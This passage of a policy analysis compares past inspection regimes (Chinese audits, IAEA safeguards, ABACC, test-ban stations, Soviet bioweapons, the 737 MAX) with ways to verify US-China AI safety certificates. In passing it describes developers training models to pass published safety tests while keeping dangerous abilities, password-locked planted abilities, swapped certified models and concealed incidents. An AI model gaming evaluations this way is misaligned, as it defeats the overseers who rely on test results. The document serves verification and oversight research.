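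By 2021, the PCAOB had cooperative agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities besides China's. One obstacle to cooperation with China was that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the working papers before the Americans saw them, according to Thomson Reuters (2021). An inspector in that position can't tell whether a thin file means the auditor did little work or an official removed pages.

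The United States never accepted Chinese inspections as a substitute for its own, but it let the companies keep selling shares to Americans, so its refusal had little practical effect. This changed after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in April 2020 that it had invented about $300 million in sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was blocking full inspections of the company's auditor. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

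In December 2021 the US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2021), formally found that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Fifteen of these firms had recently signed audits for 191 companies with a combined market value of about $1.9 trillion. Reuters' *China Plans to Remove Hurdle to Sino-U.S. Audit Cooperation* reported that roughly 270 companies were at risk of delisting in 2024.

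### China drops the rule

In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed removing the requirement that foreign regulators leave inspections to Chinese officials or rely on their results, and it adopted the change the following year. Investors had good reason to want an agreement. GlobalCapital's *False positive* (2022) reports that an index of Chinese shares traded in New York had fallen 49 percent since June 2021, and rose more than 7 percent on the first trading day after the proposal was announced.

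GlobalCapital doubted that the draft would satisfy Washington, because Chinese officials would still take part in the inspections and the draft did not explain how. Companies would also have to decide for themselves which information was too sensitive to hand over. Mike Wong, the head of a Hong Kong association of listed companies, warned of a "fine line" between protecting secrets and incomplete disclosure (Yiu, *China's new audit rules don't answer all of US-listed firms' prayers*). In a May 2022 speech summarised in *China-Based Companies* (2022), YJ Fischer, the head of the SEC's international office, called it questionable at best to withhold audit papers on national security grounds.

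The two governments signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions the board had set. The board would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, would see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and would be able to interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

The board tested whether China would keep to these terms rather than treating the signature as evidence that it would. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and designed the inspections partly to test access. The inspectors chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents halfway through and again at the end, to see whether they would arrive on time. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another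 audit to the sample. The PCAOB reported that it had received everything it requested, with nothing blacked out, and in December it withdrew its finding against China.

The choice of audits made this a demanding test. Access to the files of a state-owned company in a sensitive industry was much better evidence than access to those of a restaurant chain, from which the Americans would have learned very little, because even a government with something to hide would gladly open them.

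Two weeks before the agreement, five of the largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the burden of compliance. The PCAOB still had state-owned companies in its sample, but it could not inspect audits of these five done after they left. The Chinese government may have been more willing to give the PCAOB access once some of the most sensitive companies were leaving the exchange.

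### What the inspectors found

In May 2023 the PCAOB published its first reports on two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It had inspected four audits at each firm. All four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's had serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts could still have been correct.

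In total, seven of the eight audits were deficient, compared with about 40 percent across all the firms the board inspected that year. Eight audits are very few, and the inspectors choose those with a higher risk of error, so the figures don't show that Chinese auditors were twice as bad. In its report on KPMG Huazhen, the PCAOB cautions against comparing firms. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, called the rates unacceptable but said that first inspections in other countries had found similar problems.

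The comparison with other first inspections suggests that the inspectors found ordinary weaknesses that no outsider had made the firms fix. They reported no state-directed fraud. If Washington had relied on the Chinese regulators, its main mistake would probably have been accepting mediocre work, which a foreign government worried about deception can easily overlook.

That November, the board fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Two of the firms belonged to PwC and had failed to stop staff from sharing answers to internal training tests.

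Chinese regulators have punished auditors too. In September 2024 they suspended PwC's mainland firm for six months and fined it 441 million yuan (about $62 million) over its audits of Evergrande, a property developer that had overstated its revenue by tens of billions of dollars. Chinese investors and home buyers suffered most from Evergrande's collapse, so Beijing had its own reasons to act, as it would over an AI breach it had not approved. But the penalty came nearly three years after Evergrande defaulted in 2021.

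### The agreement in its fifth year

The agreement was still working in late 2026, although American officials had become more suspicious of it. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He called this one of the main issues for the new board and wanted to know whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*).

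Companies can avoid the inspections by changing auditors. In September 2022, the SEC's chief accountant warned that Chinese companies were replacing local lead auditors with firms elsewhere, according to Mondaq. About 70 companies from mainland China listed in the United States in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and most used auditors outside China, according to the board member's speech. The PCAOB can inspect many of those auditors, but the companies' factories, bank accounts and staff are still in China, which may make them harder for a distant auditor to check.

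China also requires accounting firms to store their working papers on the mainland and obtain approval before exporting them, according to Caixin Global's *Accounting Firms in China Required to Store Audit Data on Mainland* (2024). The Cyberspace Administration, which runs the filing system for AI, issued these measures jointly with the finance ministry. American access therefore still depends on Beijing's permission, and the PCAOB can respond to a refusal by reinstating its finding.

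In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first head of the PCAOB to observe inspections on the mainland. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards in China and called continued full access the key to cooperation.

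It is harder to tell whether Chinese audits have improved. The board member said in 2025 that inspectors had reported critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm they examined. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) does not list China separately in its 2025 figures.

| Auditors inspected | Audits with serious deficiencies, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
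| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest American firms | 20% | 8% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Chinese affiliates of the large firms belong to the third group, the only one in the table that got worse. After four years of inspections, American officials know much more about Chinese audits than they did in 2021. They also have evidence that China will open sensitive files when the consequences of refusing are serious enough.

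### Nuclear material and the state's own records

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses a state's own oversight and checks it at the same time, whereas the United States replaced Chinese inspections with its own. INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires each state to run a national system that accounts for all its nuclear material. The IAEA verifies that system's findings and must make independent measurements. It must also take "due account" of how effective the system is, so a state with an effective system can expect fewer inspections but can't avoid them altogether.

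INFCIRC/153 also lists what the agency should consider when it decides how closely to inspect a country, including how independent nuclear plant operators are from the people who keep the national accounts of nuclear material. This criterion evidently reflects the view that a regulator too close to the industry deserves less credit, even if its calculations are correct.

The calculation at the centre of the system resembles a stock check. If a plant starts a period with an amount *B* of plutonium, receives *R*, ships out *S* and has *E* at the end, the amount missing from the books is:

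Material unaccounted for = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

A plant that begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg should have 510 kg. If inspectors find only 507 kg, 3 kg is missing. It may be stuck in pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a large plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's figure. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and samples, because accounting records alone can't rule out theft.

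The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a state declares with what IAEA inspectors find, and with other information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026) says in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the system works because the agency compares these overlapping sources.

North Korea shows what independent measurement can add to a state's own declarations. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant, and chemical analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had exposed a false declaration by a secretive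 government, but they could not make North Korea comply, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iraq evaded IAEA safeguards by not declaring all of its nuclear activities. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared and found it in order. After the war, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, parts of it at a research centre they had been visiting for years. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets the agency ask about more activities and visit more places, but only in countries that accept it.

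### Two rivals inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, the rivals Argentina and Brazil both had military governments and secret programmes to enrich uranium, and each had good reason to wonder what the other was building. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they went further than most states by creating a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones.

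Each country thus receives reports from its own specialists, who have no reason to protect the other side. The arrangement is also symmetrical, which made it easier for proud governments to accept. An Argentine inspector who demanded too much in Brazil could expect Brazilian inspectors to demand as much in Argentina.

Under an agreement that Brazil and Argentina signed with the IAEA, also in 1991, the agency uses ABACC's work but draws its own conclusions. Without this independent check, outsiders might have wondered whether the two rivals had agreed to overlook each other's projects. When Brazil put panels around its centrifuges at Resende to protect the design, the IAEA spent much of 2004 negotiating how much its inspectors could see.

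ABACC, the nuclear inspectorate shared by Argentina and Brazil, has lasted for 35 years, but it depends on trust that the two countries built before it existed. Both had returned to civilian government by 1985, and their presidents visited each other's enrichment sites in 1987 and 1988. The United States and China could copy ABACC's legal text within weeks, but they have so far done nothing comparable to those visits.

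### Self-inspection and the sealed stations

When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958, scientists from both sides had just agreed in Geneva that a network of about 160 to 170 land stations could detect most tests. The governments then argued over who would staff the stations on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union wanted mainly Soviet citizens, with a few foreign observers. The Americans objected that this was "self-inspection", because the staff who recorded a suspicious tremor would work for the government that might have caused it.

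The objection mattered most for underground tests. Other countries could detect the radioactive debris of a large explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake. Soviet leaders feared that foreign staff, especially the teams that would inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, would spy for NATO.

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed replacing most of the foreign staff with automatic seismic stations in sealed containers on each country's territory. The host would look after each station and periodically hand the sealed instruments over to an international centre, which would read the records and check for tampering. The host could still smash the box or cut off its power, but could not do so secretly.

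The proposed stations would have removed much of the need to trust Soviet technicians. They would also have helped an honest Soviet government, because their records could show that an earthquake was not a nuclear test. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that he would accept three such stations and two or three foreign inspections a year. The Americans wanted more stations and at least seven inspections, and neither side moved far enough to reach a deal.

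The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which would have needed cooperation inside the other country to monitor, and both governments went on testing underground for decades.

Host countries run some of the stations in the monitoring network for the 1996 comprehensive nuclear test ban, and digital signatures show whether anyone has altered the data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting. Moscow said that sending the data was voluntary. Foreign analysts lost some measurements and became more suspicious because the stations had stopped transmitting.

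### Official denials about Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and was one of its three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. At about the same time it set up Biopreparat, an organisation of tens of thousands of people that made vaccines and other medical products in public and developed biological weapons in secret. For 15 years other governments had little more than Soviet assurances of compliance.

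In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it. In 1988 a group of Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented the meat explanation to American scientists, with medical details and photographs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and one of the best-informed Western experts, had found the explanation plausible.

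This is an awkward precedent for Sheehan's view that a serious conversation between specialists can reveal whether the other side understands a risk. The Soviet doctors understood anthrax and had treated real patients, and their expertise made a false account more convincing. Some of them may have believed what they said.

People inside the country eventually exposed the truth. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Meselson later went to Sverdlovsk himself, and his team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the day of the leak.

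In January 1991 British and American specialists toured four Soviet Biopreparat sites and left more suspicious but without proof. They saw production equipment and explosive test chambers that made little sense for civilian medicine. Their hosts denied any weapons work and kept them out of some rooms. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the foreign teams.

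A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, so a short visit to a site that the host has prepared may show very little about what the site is used for, and the same is true of a visit to a data centre.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Countries that import aircraft usually rely heavily on the regulator of the country that designed them. They review selected points and accept the rest, because repeating the whole process would take years. The Boeing 737 MAX was approved this way, and its problems did not come from a hostile government. The FAA approved it in 2017, and other countries followed, including China. That October, the FAA and its Chinese counterpart also signed new procedures for recognising each other's approvals.

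The FAA had in turn left much of the detailed work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could automatically push the nose down, using readings from one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials did not learn of the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about it. Foreign regulators that accepted the FAA's approval were unknowingly relying on the incomplete information Boeing had given the FAA.

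A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded its fleet of nearly 100 on 11 March, pointing out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the US regulator, the FAA, told other countries that the MAX was airworthy. Most of them grounded it anyway, and the United States followed on 13 March.

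The Chinese regulator noticed a pattern alarming enough to outweigh the FAA's assurance, even though it did not know the details of the software fault, and it had the authority to ground the aircraft. The decision was right, although it may have been easier to make because China was in a trade war with the United States at the time.

Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, joined a review of how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. They concluded that the agency had not known enough about the plane's flight-control software to assess it independently. European regulators carried out their own review and test flights before they let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Safety concerns probably explain part of that delay and trade relations may explain some of it too, but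 an outsider can't easily tell how much each contributed. A state with the right to stop relying on a rival's regulator can also use that right to hurt the rival's industry.

### Why some arrangements worked

Relying on foreign regulators works more often than the famous failures suggest. Aircraft cross borders every day with foreign certificates that nobody has reason to question, and these flights rarely make the news. Differences between the cases help to explain why reliance worked in some and failed in others.

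| Case | Who chose what to examine | Evidence outside the host's control | What a refusal would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audits before 2020 | Chinese regulators | Little, except when a company collapsed | Almost nothing |
| Chinese audits since 2022 | American inspectors | Complete files and interviews to compare | Access to American investors |
| IAEA safeguards | The IAEA, mainly at declared sites | Samples, seals and foreign intelligence | Possible UN sanctions |
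| ABACC | A joint agency | Reports from the rival's own specialists | The right to inspect the rival |
| Soviet biological weapons | Soviet officials | Defectors and hidden tissue samples | Very little before 1990 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA and Boeing | Two crashes and flight-tracking data | Foreign bans on the aircraft |

The side receiving the evidence learned the most when it chose what to examine. The PCAOB learned more from eight audits it chose itself than it could have from many more selected by Chinese officials. In 1991, by contrast, the Soviet hosts decided which rooms their visitors saw.

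A refusal also has to be visible and carry a heavy penalty. China refused PCAOB inspections for a decade without losing anything, then allowed them less than two years after Congress set a penalty for refusing. North Korea is an exception, because it accepted isolation to keep its weapons. A penalty that works on a government worried about its stock market may fail when a government thinks its survival is at stake.

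In all the successful arrangements, domestic regulators supplied access, records and local knowledge, and an outside body could check the result. Chinese officials passed documents to the PCAOB and arranged its interviews. The IAEA would need far more inspectors if states kept no accounts of their nuclear material.

### Where AI differs

Auditors and nuclear inspectors can work slowly. The PCAOB finished its first inspections in China in November 2022 and published the reports the following May. It gives firms a year to correct weaknesses in their quality control. An audit from 2021 does not change in the meantime, but an AI developer may have released several new models by then, and a fault found in the first might be gone or have become much more dangerous.

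Inspectors in the older fields also know what they are measuring. American auditing standards are written down, and chemists in Vienna and Pyongyang should get the same result from the same plutonium sample. But specialists have not agreed on a test that shows whether an AI model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If an American retest contradicted a Chinese certificate, the cause might be deception, better software tools in one of the tests, or different ideas of what counts as serious. Cheating would therefore be much harder to prove than it was in North Korea's case.

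The nuclear stock check has no good equivalent for models, because copying a model, unlike removing plutonium from a store, leaves the original unchanged. Krawec suggests that inventories of data centre hardware could serve the same purpose as lists of nuclear material, but she rates their feasibility as low for now because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. Counting chips makes sense because they can't be in two places at once, but even a complete count would not reveal what the models running on them can do. Krawec has more hope for a public database of news reports, research papers and company announcements about AI, which independent researchers could build without any government's consent.

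Washington would also find it harder to apply pressure over AI. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and Congress could threaten to cut off their access. In AI, the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some American developers refuse Chinese customers, so Washington has less left to withhold. It could offer to relax the restrictions instead, but Sheehan and others want to keep such bargains out of safety talks.

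The audit agreement was also one-sided. China opened its accounting firms to American inspectors because Chinese companies wanted access to an American market. A deal on red lines would cover American models too, and Beijing would be unlikely to let foreigners choose which Chinese models to examine unless Chinese specialists could do the same with American ones. ABACC is a better precedent for mutual inspection, but Argentina and Brazil had already shown each other their secret nuclear facilities before they created it.

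Finally, a state that distrusts a foreign aircraft or auditor can protect itself without the other state's permission. China told its airlines to stop flying the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States could have closed its stock exchanges to Chinese companies. A government that stops believing a rival's certificate for an AI model can ban the model at home, but it can't stop the rival from running the model in its own data centres or using it to attack computers abroad.

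## Transparency measures that would make a certificate more credible

A state usually can't stop a rival from running a dangerous model at home, so it needs to find out early if a certificate is wrong. Several measures could help without opening the rival's data centres to inspectors. The table lists them roughly in order of how much control over information the certifying state gives up. Washington and Beijing have agreed to only one of these, the incident channel, and have not yet explained how it will work.

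| Measure | What it is most likely to reveal | What the certifying state gives away | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods, thresholds and failures | Weak tests that miss unsanctioned breaches | Some knowledge of its tests | British test reports, China's published standard |
| Naming the exact version | A swap of one model for another | How often its companies change their models | File codes for open-weight models |
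| Testing the same open-weight model | How skilled the testers are | Some testing techniques | Joint exercises by safety institutes, without China |
| Incident channel | Unsanctioned breaches that cause accidents | Its own failures | The US-China channel announced in September 2026 |
| Reciprocal observers | Careless testing | Testing tools and some of a model's abilities | A US-Soviet nuclear experiment in 1988 |
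| Retests of released models | False passes of either kind, if the public version has the ability | Little for open-weight models, much more if safeguards are off | Western tests of Chinese models |
| Tests in a third country | False passes among the models submitted | Company secrets, to outsiders | British tests of American and Chinese models |
| Protected whistleblowers | Breaches of either kind, including secret projects | Whatever the employee knows | Californian and EU law |

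### Publishing the tests and the failures

A regulator could publish three things with each certificate: how it tested the model, what result would have made it refuse approval, and how many other models had failed. For the Chinese company's software-writing model, the regulator might report that testers let the model attack a simulated company network 50 times, with specified tools and a day for each attempt, and that it would have refused approval after a single break-in. American specialists could then judge whether the test was rigorous enough. They would easily see the weakness of a test that gave the model only three attempts and no tools.

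China and the United States both fall well short of the transparency that would make a certificate credible. China publishes the pass marks for its security assessments, but its national list contains only the services that passed. The White House keeps its testing framework secret and faces lawsuits seeking to compel its release, according to the Center for American Progress. Either government could publish how many models it refused or sent back for changes, without naming the companies.

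Publishing test questions lets a developer train its model to refuse those particular requests while leaving the dangerous ability intact. The usual answer is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. A regulator can also check for this kind of training by mixing published questions with secret ones of similar difficulty. If a model refuses 98 percent of the published questions but only 80 percent of the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

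Disclosure can also spread dangerous methods. A full account of how testers got a model to break through a well-defended network would help criminals, and a detailed biological test could show which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Regulators could publish only the type of test and the result, and give the details to the other country's testers once the developer has fixed the fault. But those testers work for a rival government and may pass the details to its hackers.

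Delayed disclosure would reduce some of these risks. On the day of the test, the regulator would publish a hash of the complete record, which is a short code computed from its contents. A year later, when the regulator no longer used those test questions, it would hand over the record. The other state could then recompute the hash to check whether anyone had altered the record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists audit trails that are hard to falsify among its four approaches to verification. But the hash would prove only that the record had not changed since the hash was computed, so it would not expose a false result that the government had ordered from the start.

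The Center for American Progress would make an exception to secrecy for research on keeping models under human control. It wants the US and Chinese governments to commit to publishing the latest findings. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some of its own even if China did not do the same, since Chinese developers could build the safeguards into open-weight models used around the world.

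### Identifying the exact model

A certificate for a chatbot is of little use if the company changes the model the following week. To identify the version it certified, a regulator could print a hash of the model's weights file on the certificate. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, from which nobody can reconstruct the model. The certificate should also include hashes of the model's standing instructions and safety filters, which affect its behaviour as much as some changes to the weights.

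Certificates for open-weight models could easily identify the exact model that was examined. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models, already displays a SHA-256 code for each large file. If Chinese regulators printed these codes on their approvals, anyone could check whether the model on the site was the one the regulators had examined.

Outsiders don't have the file for a closed model, so they can't make the comparison. The code would still prevent the regulator from later claiming that it had tested something else, and an inspector or defector who obtained the file could check it against the code. Foreign testers could also send questions from the original test to the company's public service and compare the answers. This is weaker evidence, because the same model can answer a question differently each time, and a company that recognised the testers could direct their questions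 to the certified version.

Harmless changes to a model are also a problem, because regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test. For example, companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the code even if the behaviour stays almost the same. Harack and colleagues list registries of models and attestation of model fingerprints as possible verification mechanisms. These would reveal little sensitive information, since a rival would mainly learn how often companies update their products.

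### Testing the same open-weight model

Testers in both countries could examine a model that anyone can download, so no developer would have to reveal anything. They would agree on the file, test it separately for the same ability, seal their results and then exchange them. If the Americans found that the model could break into a network and the Chinese did not, the two teams would look for the reason.

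The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has long tested laboratories in a similar way. It sends each laboratory the same set of samples, some of which contain traces of chemicals related to weapons. Only laboratories that identify these chemicals reliably may analyse samples from its inspections, and both Chinese and American laboratories have qualified.

Organisers could assess AI testers by giving them models with a planted ability. Researchers can train a model to fail at a task unless the request contains a password, so the organisers know what a good tester should find. If Chinese testers discovered six of ten planted abilities, American officials could replace the guess in the earlier worked example with a measured detection rate. With a sample of only ten, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

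The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center wants a working group to find out what Beijing means, and expects Washington to consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods and pre-deployment testing, and suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

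In November 2024, safety institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. A US-China test might well use a Chinese model, since both countries have reason to know what these models can do. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents after safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests.

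Agreed methods would also help with accusations. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. The two governments have no shared procedure for settling such a claim.

A poor score might not mean poor testing, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks would hesitate to show its best tools to a rival. Even a good score would not show whether the regulator acts on what it finds.

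### The incident channel as a test of candour

The channel agreed at the September summit is still largely undefined. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as one Washington was going to propose. Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne published them, added no details.

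The channel's main purpose is to prevent a crisis. Xiao warns that, when trust is low, a government could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate. The risk of retaliation gives the government that had the accident a selfish reason to report it quickly.

It could also show whether a state's regulator reports bad news. The receiving government would compare the alerts it gets with incidents it has discovered through its own intelligence, the press or the victims. Suppose that over two years American agencies learn of ten serious incidents at Chinese developers and keep quiet about them. In the same period Beijing reports 12 incidents, including six of those ten. Biologists use a simple formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping counts, and it works here too:

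Estimated total = (reported × independently known) ÷ found in both lists

The estimate is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20 incidents. The two lists cover 16 of them, so about four would be missing from both. This assumes that Beijing is equally likely to report an incident whether or not Washington could discover it. But a government has more reason to admit what its rival will probably find out anyway, so the real number missing would tend to be higher than four. An alert that arrives before any outsider could have known of the incident is also better evidence of candour than one that follows a newspaper story.

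An alert may be late or missing because officials didn't know about the incident, not because they hid it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents in 2026, and Washington could not have told Beijing about it before then. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who asks whether the governments will use the channel effectively and considers private companies a missing element. Xiao writes that in both countries, companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. A duty on governments to alert each other would therefore have to start with a duty on companies to alert their own government.

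Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information about risks and domestic governance, set notification procedures and review incidents. These incident reviews might reveal the most about a regulator. If a certified Chinese model attacked a foreign bank, American officials could ask which version the regulator had tested, what it had found and whether it had changed the test since the attack.

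Godek and Elmgren base their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such forums last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Lim and Kok recall an earlier failure in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

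Silence on the AI channel could mean that nothing has happened, that somebody is hiding an incident, or that relations are bad. The two governments could reduce this ambiguity by exchanging a message every month, even if only to say there is nothing to report. A regulator that concealed an incident would then have to lie, and the other side might later be able to prove it.

The channel would do little to expose a state-backed breach. A government is unlikely to announce its own secret operation, and it could use the channel to describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Honest alerts also carry risks, since they can reveal a flaw that others could exploit or show that a company has an unusually capable model.

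The leaders of two American developers want wider arrangements. Roytburg reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for fast, shared incident reporting. The United States and China have started with alerts, the last step in Amodei's plan.

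### Observers at each other's tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites. The Americans wanted to measure the size of underground tests with a cable buried near the explosion, while the Soviets preferred seismic readings from far away. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September, and the teams tried both methods. Two years later the governments agreed on verification rules that allowed a treaty they had signed in 1974 to enter into force.

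An observer at an AI test would watch the staff compute the model's code, set up the tools and run the test, then check that the written result matched what had happened. The observer would not need to touch the model or see its weights. Such a visit could expose careless work, such as giving up after three attempts or ignoring a tool that failed to start. The observer would learn more if they could choose a test at short notice from a list of planned ones and draw some of the questions at random.

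A government could deceive observers by running an honest test on a harmless model, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed how little a prepared visit may reveal. Observers are therefore better at detecting poor regulation than a cover-up.

The visit would also reveal testing techniques and something of what an unreleased model can do. Washington could not admit a Chinese official to the National Security Agency's classified reviews, so any exchange would probably begin with CAISI's unclassified work. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have few opportunities to meet and need to be able to join technical talks without worrying about future travel or academic exchanges. Xiao suggests virtual platforms or meetings in third countries. Observers could follow a test by video, but this would make the test easier to stage. Harack and colleagues include human inspectors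 among their verification mechanisms, but neither government has announced any exchange of observers for AI tests.

### Retesting a sample of certified models

The receiving state could also retest some of the certified models. Even a small sample has a reasonable chance of exposing a regulator that passes dangerous models.

Suppose a regulator has certified 20 models and that two of them should have failed. Inspectors draw *n* models at random. The chance that they draw at least one of the two is:

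1 − [(20 − *n*) × (19 − *n*)] ÷ (20 × 19)

With five models drawn, this is 1 − (15 × 14) ÷ 380, or about 45 percent. With ten, it is about 76 percent. But the retest may miss the ability in a bad model that is drawn. The table gives the chance of exposing at least one false pass, given the probability shown that the retest catches each bad model it examines.

| Models drawn | Perfect retest | Retest catches 60% | Retest catches 30% |
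|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 45% | 28% | 15% |
| 10 of 20 | 76% | 51% | 28% |
| All 20 | 100% | 84% | 51% |

Examining all 20 models with a retest that catches 30 percent is no better than examining 10 with a retest that catches 60 percent. A state with limited money might do better to improve its tests than to retest more models.

The retest also has to differ from the original test. If the regulator passed the two models because its tools were poor, a foreign tester with the same tools would probably pass them too. Repeating the original test would still expose the false certificate if the regulator had found the abilities and an official had ordered it to ignore them.

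Retesting certified models can produce false alarms. Suppose every certificate is correct, but the retest wrongly fails one compliant model in 20. If ten models are retested, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. A single retest that contradicts a certificate should therefore lead to a third test, with both sides present, before either government accuses the other of cheating.

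The inspectors must draw the sample from a complete list. If the regulator leaves both bad models off, the chance of finding one is zero no matter how many models the inspectors draw. If it leaves one off, the chance of finding a bad model in a sample of five falls from 45 to 26 percent, even with a perfect retest. The regulator should therefore commit to the list before the draw, for instance by publishing its hash, and should not control the random numbers that select the models. Inspectors could check for omissions by comparing the list with app stores, company announcements and open-weight platforms.

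Neither country has a suitable list to sample from yet. The United States has not published a complete list of the models CAISI has tested. China's list of filed generative AI services had 1,245 entries at the end of October, but it leaves out thousands of possible updates, and most of the services on it are probably unremarkable. If only two of the 1,245 were false passes, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 1.6 percent of the time. It would make more sense to sample from a separate list of the most capable models and let inspectors add a few they have particular reason to suspect.

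American and British testers already examine Chinese open-weight models without asking permission, but Chinese testers can at best use closed American models as ordinary customers, with the safeguards on. A long series of test questions can also look like an attempt to copy the model through distillation, which Washington has accused Chinese companies of doing. An agreement could give official testers registered accounts with a fixed number of questions, so that developers would not mistake their tests for copying.

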